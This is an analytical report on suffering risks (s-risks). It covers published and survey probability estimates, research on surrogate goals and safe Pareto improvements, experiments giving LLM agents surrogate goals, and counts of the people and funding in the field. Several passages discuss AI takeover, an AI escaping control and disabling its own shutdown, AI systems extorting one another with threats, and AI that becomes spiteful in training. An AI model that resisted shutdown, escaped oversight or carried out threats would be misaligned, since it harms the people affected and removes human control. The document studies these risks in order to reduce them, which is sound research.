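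Differences in definition probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Daniel's examples suggest that he would give a higher figure than 80,000 Hours even if both estimated the chance of a vast future with more suffering than happiness and compared it with the chance of extinction from all causes. They would still disagree about how often a powerful civilisation or AI system indifferent to suffering would find it useful to cause a lot of it, and how often anyone would stop it.

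### Published numbers

The essayist Brian Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. He gives this estimate in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he first wrote in 2011 and last updated in 2019.

He reaches this conclusion by comparing the ways space colonisation could reduce or increase suffering. Colonists might rescue wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, and the colonists might spread Earth's wildlife instead. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would probably grow unless very few of those minds suffered.

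Tomasik's main reason for doubt is that aliens might colonise the same region if we don't. He supposes that alien colonisation would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonisation guided by human values only half a unit. If people lost control of the process, he assumes the result would be as bad as alien colonisation. He sets the chance of losing control at 50 per cent for illustration, though he thinks this may well be too low. Colonisation from Earth would then cause 0.75 units on average, so it would reduce suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come were above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

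His 70 per cent is the probability of any net increase in suffering, however small, if colonisation happens. It is not the probability of an s-risk, and it does not take happiness into account, so a person could accept it and still expect a wonderful future.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has estimated the probability of a different event, AI takeover, at 22 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his post. This is made up of 15 per cent from AI systems that humans build and 7 per cent from other sources. He calls these rough personal estimates and distinguishes takeover from extinction and from bad futures without extinction. More recently, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. An AI that took control might kill everyone,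 leave people alone or cause enormous suffering, and Christiano does not give separate probabilities for these outcomes in either statement.

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, three researchers compiled a database of probability estimates between 2017 and 2020, and Michael Aird then built a spreadsheet of his own. One of the best-known estimates comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6. Ord says his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

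Aird warns that most estimates within each of his categories are not for exactly the same thing. Some cover extinction and others cover all existential catastrophes, the time periods differ, and the estimator's assumptions are often unclear. The campaign group PauseAI, which lists people's stated probabilities of disaster from AI, likewise notes that definitions differ and that many people give no time horizon. Subtracting one person's extinction estimate from another's existential-risk estimate would therefore not give the probability of s-risks. Even if both estimates came from the same person, the difference would also include permanent stagnation and empty futures.

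### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions about the pace and effects of AI progress. One question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

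AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The median answer to the same general question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

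Daniel compared s-risks with extinction, but the question behind this median also covers disempowerment, so combining the two does not show that s-risks have a probability of nearly 10 per cent. For example, the future that Sotala and Gloor call value extinction would count as disempowerment even if nobody suffered. In that future, some form of humanity may survive, but an AI runs the world by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless.

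Another question in the 2023 survey, about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, comes closer to s-risks. One possible answer was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that 38 per cent of respondents gave that category at least a 10 per cent chance. A respondent who feared astronomical human suffering would presumably have put it there too, but the answers don't separate it from extinction.

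The words "for humans" also limit what the survey figures cover. A future in which people live well while trillions of digital minds suffer might be extremely good for humans, and it involves neither extinction nor disempowerment. Because the figures leave out such futures but include catastrophes without astronomical suffering, they are neither a maximum nor a minimum for the probability of s-risks.

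Other surveys have the same limitation. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper survey of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. The survey treated extinction and a comparable loss of human control before 2050 as a single risk. Three mathematics professors put that risk at 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents thought it was low, and others said that too little is known to estimate it.

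*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the probability and severity of 24 risks separately, which is a better design for comparing risks. But its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Suffering that caused no deaths or financial losses would be hard to record on that scale.

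### Forecasts about digital minds

Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) is more relevant to how s-risks might happen. It collects expert forecasts about digital minds, and many of the largest s-risk scenarios depend on such minds. The participants include the philosophers David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin, and many others took part anonymously.

A high probability of digital minds doesn't imply a high probability of s-risks. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that digital minds will exist, a 25 per cent chance that they will then number in the trillions, and a 5 per cent chance that a population of that size would mostly suffer. The chance of all three is 1 per cent. Doubling the last estimate would raise this to 2 per cent, while being certain that digital minds will exist would raise it only to 1.25 per cent. Forecasts of how many digital minds there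 would be and how they would feel are therefore more valuable to someone who already expects them to exist.

Evidence that digital minds are unlikely ever to exist could matter more. If the same expert came to think digital minds had only a 0.8 per cent chance of ever existing, the probability of an s-risk by this route would fall to 0.01 per cent.

### How reliable the judgements are

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about many similar events. If someone gives a 1 per cent probability to each of a thousand independent events, about ten should occur. We can't test forecasts of s-risks this way because there is no such series of events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of an s-risk this century and another gives 0.01 per cent. If the century passes without one, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99 per cent and the second 99.99 per cent. The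 outcome would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1, so it would barely help us choose between the two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of a hundred.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that intelligence analysts have developed highly successful forecasting techniques. But it calls quantifying existential risk speculative, and says that researchers have applied the newer methods only piecemeal. Skill at forecasting elections or wars is some evidence of good judgement, but those forecasters have more chance to learn from their mistakes than people who forecast existential catastrophes.

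Wording can change answers a great deal, even on questions that AI researchers know well. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, and more cheaply, by 2042. When they were asked when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though different definitions may explain part of it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. A question about astronomical suffering, which most respondents would never have considered, could easily be more sensitive to wording.

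Estimates depend as much on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5 per cent in response to a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. The AI Impacts samples are much broader. Korzekwa and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the opinions of people who replied may still have differed from those of people who didn't. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample.

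Selection bias is likely to be worse for s-risks because so few people study them. Someone who thinks s-risks are very improbable has little reason to spend years studying them, so a survey of specialists would probably produce high estimates. A survey of people working on extinction might have the opposite bias. 80,000 Hours, for example, says it concentrates on extinction partly because its estimate of the probability of s-risks is low.

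More opinions from the same circle add less information than independent ones would. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates or talked at length. If the errors in ten people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average of those estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

Daniel says people judge probability partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and infers that they underestimate events with no precedent. But a vivid story can make people overestimate. He opens his talk with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He says it is virtually certain that this exact story will not happen, yet anyone who has seen it has a memorable example. Each added detail makes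 such a scenario easier to picture but less probable. People may estimate too low or too high, depending on which effect is stronger, so this bias doesn't justify raising every estimate.

Even with a good sample, researchers would have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose nine experts put the probability of an s-risk at 0.01 per cent and one puts it at 10 per cent. The median is 0.01 per cent, the mean is about 1 per cent, and averaging the logarithms gives about 0.02 per cent. The choice of average could therefore change the estimated expected harm by a factor of 100, which is the most that some people think tractability can vary.

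These judgements can still be useful because they show which steps of an argument people doubt, and because a well-informed person's estimate is better than treating every probability as equally plausible. But none of these figures is reliable enough to support a decision that depends on whether the probability of s-risks is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

### What a useful survey would ask

A better survey would describe an event that people with different values could recognise. For example, respondents could estimate the probability that, by the year 3000, severe suffering within the control of a civilisation from Earth will have totalled at least a thousand times all earlier suffering on Earth. Animals and digital minds would count if they can suffer. Respondents would also estimate the probability of extinction over the same period.

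Researchers could ask in a follow-up survey what share of beings in that future would have lives dominated by severe suffering, with options such as less than 1 per cent, 1 to 50 per cent and more than half. Readers could then decide which of those futures are worse than extinction. Researchers could also ask separately about suffering as a by-product, deliberate harm and natural suffering, and about how likely each precondition is if the earlier ones are met. If two experts' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, their answers would show whether they disagreed about consciousness, space settlement or how people treat the powerless.

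The answer scale should run down to one in a billion or lower, because whole percentages can't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. Respondents should answer before seeing anyone else's estimate. Aird encourages this by offering a blank copy of his spreadsheet ahead of the database. The organisers should sample AI researchers, philosophers of mind and animal welfare scientists without regard to their interest in s-risks. They should also give different wordings to random groups to measure the effect of wording.

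Some questions should also be answered within a few years, such as whether a government will give AI systems legal protection from suffering or whether companies will keep their promises to stop using cages. Bad forecasts on these questions would be a reason to give a forecaster's longer-range estimates less weight, though good ones wouldn't prove that the forecaster can predict the year 3000.

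## What research on interventions says about tractability

Even with a reliable estimate of how likely s-risks are, we still wouldn't know whether anyone can make them less likely. In his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel claims only that reducing them is "at least minimally tractable", and he thinks people probably haven't found the best methods yet.

### Avoiding the worst without achieving the best

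DiGiovanni argues that preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than making AI safe in every respect. Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their users intend, is widely considered a very hard technical problem. Even if failure isn't the most likely result, bringing its probability close to zero may require fundamental changes in how companies develop AI. Preventing s-risks may require solving only parts of the problem. For example, developers might fail to give a system good values but still manage to remove its tendency to take revenge. If that system escaped human control, it might kill everyone, but it would be less likely to cause suffering across a galaxy.

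Daniel gives a toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, because the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would prevent long-lasting s-risks. However, a partial solution like this is useful only if it still works when everything else has gone wrong, and a system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own shutdown. Anyone who could guarantee the shutdown would already have solved much of the problem of controlling the system.

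DiGiovanni adds that the parts worth working on must be hard or obscure enough that others wouldn't solve them anyway. No company wants to sell a vengeful AI system, so some of the easier work will probably happen without help from anyone concerned about s-risks.

The argument also assumes that a few causes account for much of the suffering we should expect in the future. DiGiovanni compares this with mental illness. If most mental illness had a single root cause, removing it would be an obvious priority, but otherwise people have to treat many illnesses separately. Similarly, if future suffering has thousands of unrelated causes, removing one dangerous trait from AI systems will barely reduce it.

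### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

The general reason to doubt that s-risks are tractable is what philosophers call cluelessness. The probability of s-risks may depend on factors that people alive today will remain largely uncertain about, so we may be unable to work out which actions reduce it. A small improvement might grow into a large one over time, but unpredictable events could also stop it or make it harmful.

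A reform with a 10 per cent chance of being reversed in each decade has a 73 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, but less than a 0.003 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. If s-risks lie thousands of years away, ordinary reforms look almost useless for preventing them.

One reply is to focus on lock-in, the point at which the world enters a state that lasts a very long time. If lock-in might come soon, people only have to influence which state the world enters. In the example, the reform would probably still be in place if lock-in came after thirty years. DiGiovanni thinks the first AI system that could both defeat its competitors and protect its goals from change might bring about such a state.

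This makes the forecast shorter, but someone still has to judge which state would lead to less suffering. Suppose a project makes state A slightly more likely than state B, and its supporters are 55 per cent confident that A is better. If the project would do as much harm if they are wrong as good if they are right, it is worth only a tenth as much as it would be if they were certain. At 45 per cent confidence, it would do more harm than good on average. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that a gradual drift into a bad state may be hard to prevent.

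Another reply is to equip later people to act, since they will know more about the dangers, though they will have less time to prepare. People today could study the conditions that make s-risks more likely, learn relevant subjects such as game theory and machine learning, and promote norms of cooperation. This requires less foresight, but it still depends on later people wanting to prevent suffering and on the knowledge not helping those who want to cause it.

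There is a similar trade-off between targeted and broad work. Targeted work changes a few fairly well-understood factors, so it tends to have fewer harmful side effects, but it can fail completely if the model of the danger behind it is wrong. Broad work, such as strengthening democratic institutions, could help in scenarios nobody has imagined, but it tends to have more harmful side effects because it affects many more things.

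### Surrogate goals

Research on conflict between AI systems has produced the most concrete results. DiGiovanni says that both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation focus on it. One of the main ideas in this research is the surrogate goal, an additional goal given to an AI agent so that threats are aimed at something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later.

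*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. He tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he does about her spending $100 on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The new threat costs her the same and is as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

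The payoffs in this version are invented. Alice demands something worth 10 units to her and 10 to Bob. She would lose 2 units by carrying out either threat, and Bob would lose 50 if she carried out the harmful one. Bob's payoff comes first in each pair, and both get 0 if Alice makes no threat.

| | Harmful threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Bob's agent refuses | −50, −2 | 0, −2 |

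Bob's true payoff in the bottom right is 0, but his agent acts as if it were −50, so it refuses equally often in both columns. If it refuses one threat in five, Bob loses an average of 18 units per harmful threat and 8 per surrogate threat, while Alice gains an average of 7.6 from either kind. If it refuses nine in ten, Bob loses an average of 46 units per harmful threat and 1 per surrogate threat, while Alice loses an average of 0.8 on either kind. Bob and Alice don't have to agree on how often the agent will refuse, because at both rates the surrogate reduces Bob's loss without changing Alice's payoff. If Bob instead offered Alice money to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how the conflict would otherwise go.

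In an s-risk, the 50 units might stand for the torture of astronomical numbers of digital minds. A surrogate goal wouldn't stop one AI system from extorting resources from another, but it could prevent the torture when extortion failed.

The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must respond to surrogate threats and harmful ones in the same way, even though it may know that the surrogate threats are harmless. If it refuses surrogate threats more often, Alice will do better by making harmful ones. Alice must also believe that the surrogate goal is genuine and want the concession rather than Bob's suffering.

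Even if all this is true, Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat, because both threats are equally good for her. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats. But if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, she will keep making harmful threats and the agent will refuse more of them, so she may carry out more.

Surrogate goals could also make threats more common, since some people who would never threaten to hurt anyone might threaten to burn their own money. If the agent refuses one threat in five, Bob is worse off once he receives more than 2.25 times as many threats as before. The surrogate goal would still prevent the most serious harm, but Bob might not adopt it.

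### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, the players tell their representatives to play as well as they can. They could instead agree to restrict the representatives to some of the available strategies and have them value the outcomes differently. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if nobody does worse under it than by default, however the representatives would have played. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

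The theory's two main assumptions are that players never choose an option when another would be better for them no matter what everyone else does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their options can be matched so that each player's payoffs in one game are a fixed positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

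In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players use "token games". The players choose moves that have no effect of their own, and a binding agreement specifies what they will really do for each combination of moves. One example is based on Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is that both dare.

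| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the two games have the same structure. The extra value comes from another option, in which the second player concedes, giving the first player 8 units and the second 0. The second player would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better. Under the agreement, the second player concedes when the token moves are "dare" and "swerve", and the first player pays 3 units in return, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both choose the token move "dare", they use a lottery to decide whether to actually dare or swerve. To give each player −2 on average, the lottery must have both of them dare about 42 per cent of the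 time. The agreement therefore makes the worst outcome less common, but still possible.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that does rule out fighting. The players commit to the real actions with the highest total payoff, whatever token moves they make. Payments then give each player what those token moves would have produced in the original game. Before playing, they sell an outsider the right to any surplus. In another version of Chicken, the surplus is 24 units if both choose "dare" and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of both choosing "dare" should pay up to two thirds of a unit, which the players share. If both do choose it, each still loses 9 units, but by paying the buyer instead of fighting.

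Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often safe Pareto improvements are available by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method produced an improvement in 6.4 per cent of the games. Token games with payments between the players produced one in 46.3 per cent, but in 33 per cent of all games only one player could gain. When both can gain, they may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which creates a new bargaining problem. Payments tended to make that disagreement worse.

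The theorems are valid under their assumptions. But random games are a poor model of powerful AI systems threatening each other, so 46.3 per cent isn't an estimate of the share of conflicts people could make less harmful. The method with payments assumes that players can transfer value without loss and have no budget limits, but two AI systems with very different goals might have nothing to pay each other with. The scheme with an outside buyer also needs someone willing to take the other side of the bet.

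Others have tried to weaken the assumptions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) has players choose computer programs to act for them. If their default choices would lead to a wasteful clash, the programs "renegotiate" and switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

All these methods require the ability to make commitments that others can trust, but that ability could also make conflicts worse. Suppose two AI systems each irrevocably commit to demanding two thirds of a resource before seeing the other's demand. They would then fight, although both would have preferred an equal split. Research on commitments is therefore safer if it helps people make conditional agreements before it helps them make unconditional demands.

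### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers can give surrogate goals to agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each containing an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its online directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. The researchers wanted the modified model to give in to surrogate threats as often as the original model gave in to ordinary ones.

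The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. In the third, a three-step method, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added training in the rewriting step. Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind.

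A surrogate goal can backfire if it affects an agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat. For instance, an agent might waste resources trying to stop an artist from burning banknotes as a protest. In 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from being burned but faced no threat, the three-step method changed the probability that it would by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but had no such effect on GPT-4.

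This is good evidence that developers can add a surrogate goal to a simple agent without greatly changing the rest of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about advanced agents, partly because the models are several generations old. Also, some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to correct both tendencies before they could test surrogate goals.

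The models also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real business might respond to negative advertising with its own advertising, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment had no opponent who could choose between threats, so it didn't test whether anyone would believe in the surrogate goal and direct threats at it.

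Other work on conflict between AI systems is further from an application. DiGiovanni lists research on bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness, and on sharing information so that agents don't risk a fight because they are uncertain about each other. He also describes research on agents that make decisions in similar ways. If one such agent cooperates, that is evidence that the others will too, even if they never communicate. AI companies could help by coordinating, because systems they train separately might learn incompatible standards for a fair deal.

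### Preventing near misses

In a near miss, an error turns an almost successful design into one that causes suffering. Proposals for preventing near misses are mostly theoretical, and OpenAI's goal-reversing bug doesn't show which safeguards would work in a powerful system.

Something like a surrogate goal might also help if an error reversed an AI system's goals. Designers could make the system rank a harmless object, such as a particular pattern of coloured tiles, as worse than any amount of suffering. After a reversal, the system would fill space with tiles instead of suffering minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in an article about keeping AI systems away from "hyperexistential" risks, which are risks of outcomes worse than extinction.

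The safeguard could be dangerous if no error occurred. The system might take extreme and harmful measures to stop anyone from making the tiles, and people could easily blackmail it by threatening to make them. The safeguard also wouldn't help if the system had a flawed idea of happiness, because that flaw wouldn't reverse its attitude to the tiles.

Ordinary alignment research could make near misses more likely rather than less. If it moves systems closer to human values, some may end up almost right. In an invented example, a complete failure leads to an s-risk 1 per cent of the time, a near miss always does, and a success never does.

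| | Without extra alignment research | With extra alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 50% | 40% |
| Near miss | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Success | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Total probability of an s-risk | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The research makes success much more likely, but the extra near misses cancel its benefit for s-risks. If the probability of a near miss rose only to 0.15 per cent, the research would reduce the total s-risk. But it could still increase expected suffering if near misses caused worse suffering than complete failures.

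Alignment research could also reduce or increase s-risks in other ways. An uncontrolled AI system might run calculations that contain suffering minds or start destructive conflicts, and better alignment would make both less likely. It would also give people more time to think before they settled space. But a system that faithfully follows its users' wishes can serve a cruel user, and people with ordinary values might spread sentient life without making sure it was happy. DiGiovanni therefore considers it unlikely that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks. Its overall effect is hard to determine, which isn't evidence that it increases them.

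### Keeping malevolent people from power

DiGiovanni suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than controlling AI systems, because people are easier to understand and predict. AI companies could protect their systems from hackers and use checks and balances to prevent any one person from taking control. DiGiovanni also cites David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 work on malevolent actors to support the idea that more stable democracies may help keep such people out of power.

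The evidence is mainly about the problem rather than how well interventions work. The finding that sadism and related traits tend to occur together doesn't show that a particular safeguard would keep people with those traits from power. Existing political safeguards may also weaken, because a dictator with obedient AI systems would depend less on soldiers and officials.

One proposal is to test candidates for powerful positions for malevolence. Suppose one candidate in 100 is dangerously malevolent, and a test identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 candidates, it would flag 90 malevolent people and 990 others, so only one in twelve of those flagged would be malevolent. That error rate might be acceptable for a few extremely powerful positions with plenty of good applicants. But skilled manipulators might be the best at passing the test,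 and whoever ran it could use it to exclude rivals.

Better security can also backfire, because measures that keep outsiders away from an AI system strengthen the position of the people who already control it. If one of those people is malevolent, security without internal checks could make an s-risk more likely.

The same concern applies to AI systems that become spiteful during training. Developers could try to avoid training methods that reward spite, but a system might need some willingness to retaliate so that others don't exploit it. Removing that willingness entirely could invite more threats, so developers have to distinguish useful deterrence from a desire to cause harm.

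### Changing values and institutions

Broad work is based on the observation that an s-risk can happen only if the most powerful agents aren't motivated enough to prevent it. DiGiovanni infers that persuading people to care more about severe suffering might reduce every kind of s-risk. This seems right for s-risks caused by indifference, but less so for those caused by conflict between agents who already care.

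People could promote suffering-focused ethics, argue against punishing wrongdoers for its own sake, or encourage concern for more kinds of beings. The campaigns against battery cages are evidence that advocacy can change how companies treat animals, but much weaker evidence that it can change how a civilisation will treat digital minds centuries from now.

Concern for more kinds of beings could increase suffering, because people who value the lives of animals or digital minds may want to create more of them. If greater concern halved the share of beings with wretched lives from 10 to 5 per cent but tripled the total population, the number of wretched lives would rise by half. Greater concern could also make near misses worse, because an AI system trained to care about more kinds of beings would have more potential victims if its goals went wrong.

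Promoting suffering-focused ethics has different dangers. People with other values may respond by promoting their own views, leaving both sides to spend money and achieve nothing. Some converts may also take drastic action because they are overconfident about how to reduce suffering. DiGiovanni recommends encouraging moral reflection in ways that thoughtful people with different views would welcome, and teaching caution along with concern for suffering.

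He similarly warns that if one group lobbies governments against space exploration and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out. Both might do better by agreeing to exploration with strong protections against suffering. DiGiovanni thinks it is risky to promote space settlement for the sake of wild animals on other planets, because settlers might create much more suffering than they relieve. He thinks it is safer to make people more willing to help those animals if settlement happens anyway.

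Political reform may have fewer obvious drawbacks. The Center for Reducing Suffering has studied ways to reduce polarisation and make compromise easier. In a political system that allows compromise, a minority who care about powerless beings might secure protections that require little sacrifice from the majority. International cooperation could also slow races to develop new technology, in which developers have a reason to neglect precautions against unlikely disasters. But stability is beneficial only if the institutions are good, because a very stable government that ignored digital minds could keep ignoring them for centuries.

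The case for these benefits rests on plausible reasoning rather than studies that connect political reform to s-risks. Daniel concedes that people don't yet understand very well how broad work affects the long-term future.

He also considers whether the subject is too strange to attract support. In 2017 he pointed out that almost everyone had ridiculed, dismissed or misrepresented concern about superintelligent AI ten years earlier, and that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book on the subject. This shows that an unusual concern can become respectable. But that book was about a danger to its readers, and people may be slower to accept concern for digital minds that don't exist yet.

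### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured a reduction in the probability of any s-risk, and nobody can do so directly, because that would require comparing a group of civilisations that adopted a safeguard with a group that didn't. The only way to get a number is to estimate each step between a project and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI systems carrying out threats will cause an s-risk. Suppose also that a research programme has a 1 per cent chance of persuading developers to use surrogate goals when they otherwise wouldn't, and that those goals would prevent the catastrophe 20 per cent of the time. The programme then reduces the probability of an s-risk by 2 in a million. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the programme backfires and raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would cancel that benefit.

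The experiments with language models are relevant to only part of the 20 per cent, namely whether an agent with a surrogate goal behaves as intended. The other numbers are guesses. Developers' motives make the 1 per cent especially hard to estimate. A surrogate goal protects its owner, so companies may readily adopt the idea once they understand it, but may also develop it without help from people who work on s-risks.

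The organisations involved treat tractability as an open question. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) announced that the Center on Long-Term Risk would study when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. They also said that many promising technical measures depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. At the end of that year, the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

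Researchers could still measure some intermediate steps. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest testing how much other agents can extract from an agent by using each kind of threat. A test in which opponents could learn from experience and choose their own threats would show whether they switched to the harmless ones, whether they made more threats overall, and how often they still carried out the harmful ones. Researchers could also record whether AI companies adopt these safeguards and whether they keep them when a competitor doesn't.

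## What counts of people and money say about neglectedness

Very few people work mainly on s-risks. In his 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel said his own organisation was the only one he knew of in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible) that explicitly focused on reducing them. In a profile first published in 2022, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. The profile doesn't break down this estimate, but the two organisations it names are small enough for their staff to be counted individually.

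### Two small organisations

In November 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, six of them researchers. The center also had four research affiliates, and eight summer fellows had joined that year.

The organisation used to be larger. It had 17 employees in 2024, according to *Center on Long-term Risk*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales. That figure may include some of the ten interns who joined for two months that summer, which would explain part of the fall. Planned spending also fell by 29 per cent, from £2.11 million in the median forecast of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2024 to £1.50 million in its *2025 Budget*. Both figures exclude depreciation and the fund from which it makes grants.

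Lack of money probably wasn't the main reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) reports unrestricted reserves of £2.52 million, enough for about 20 months of spending at the 2025 rate. The Center's executive director stepped down around the end of 2024, and its research director left in August 2025. In December 2025, the Center was trying to raise $400,000, partly to hire three to five people.

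The other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), is much cheaper to run. It had seven people in late 2025, after four new members joined. Its budget had historically been about $125,000 a year, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. A co-founder explained that many of the seven were part-time, so they did the work of about five full-time staff, and that he didn't need a regular salary. Money is therefore a poor measure of effort here, since some of the labour is nearly free.

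| Organisation | People | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 9 staff and 4 affiliates (November 2026) | £1.50 million (2025) |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | 7, or about 5 full-time (late 2025) | At least $200,000 (expected for 2026) |

The total is 20 people and about $2.1 million a year, at $1.30 to the pound. Not all of this goes to s-risks, because the Center for Reducing Suffering also writes about ethics and present suffering. But the total leaves out people who work on s-risks independently or at organisations with broader aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund made three grants worth £128,874 in 2024, including one for an independent project on safe Pareto improvements. The estimate of "fewer than 50" people still seems about right.

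The field also depends on a small circle of supporters, and could shrink quickly if one or two large donors lost interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk gets its money from individual donors and from institutions including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures, according to its *Transparency* page. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both the Center and Macroscopic Ventures, and the Center has advised Macroscopic on its grants. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Transparency* page mentions only individual supporters.

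### Comparison with other problems

80,000 Hours estimated in 2026 that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. (Its figure of under 10,000 is for researchers working on frontier AI, not for people trying to make AI safe.) If 50 people work on s-risks, 20 times as many work on alignment and control, and the ratio is higher if the true number for s-risks is well below 50.

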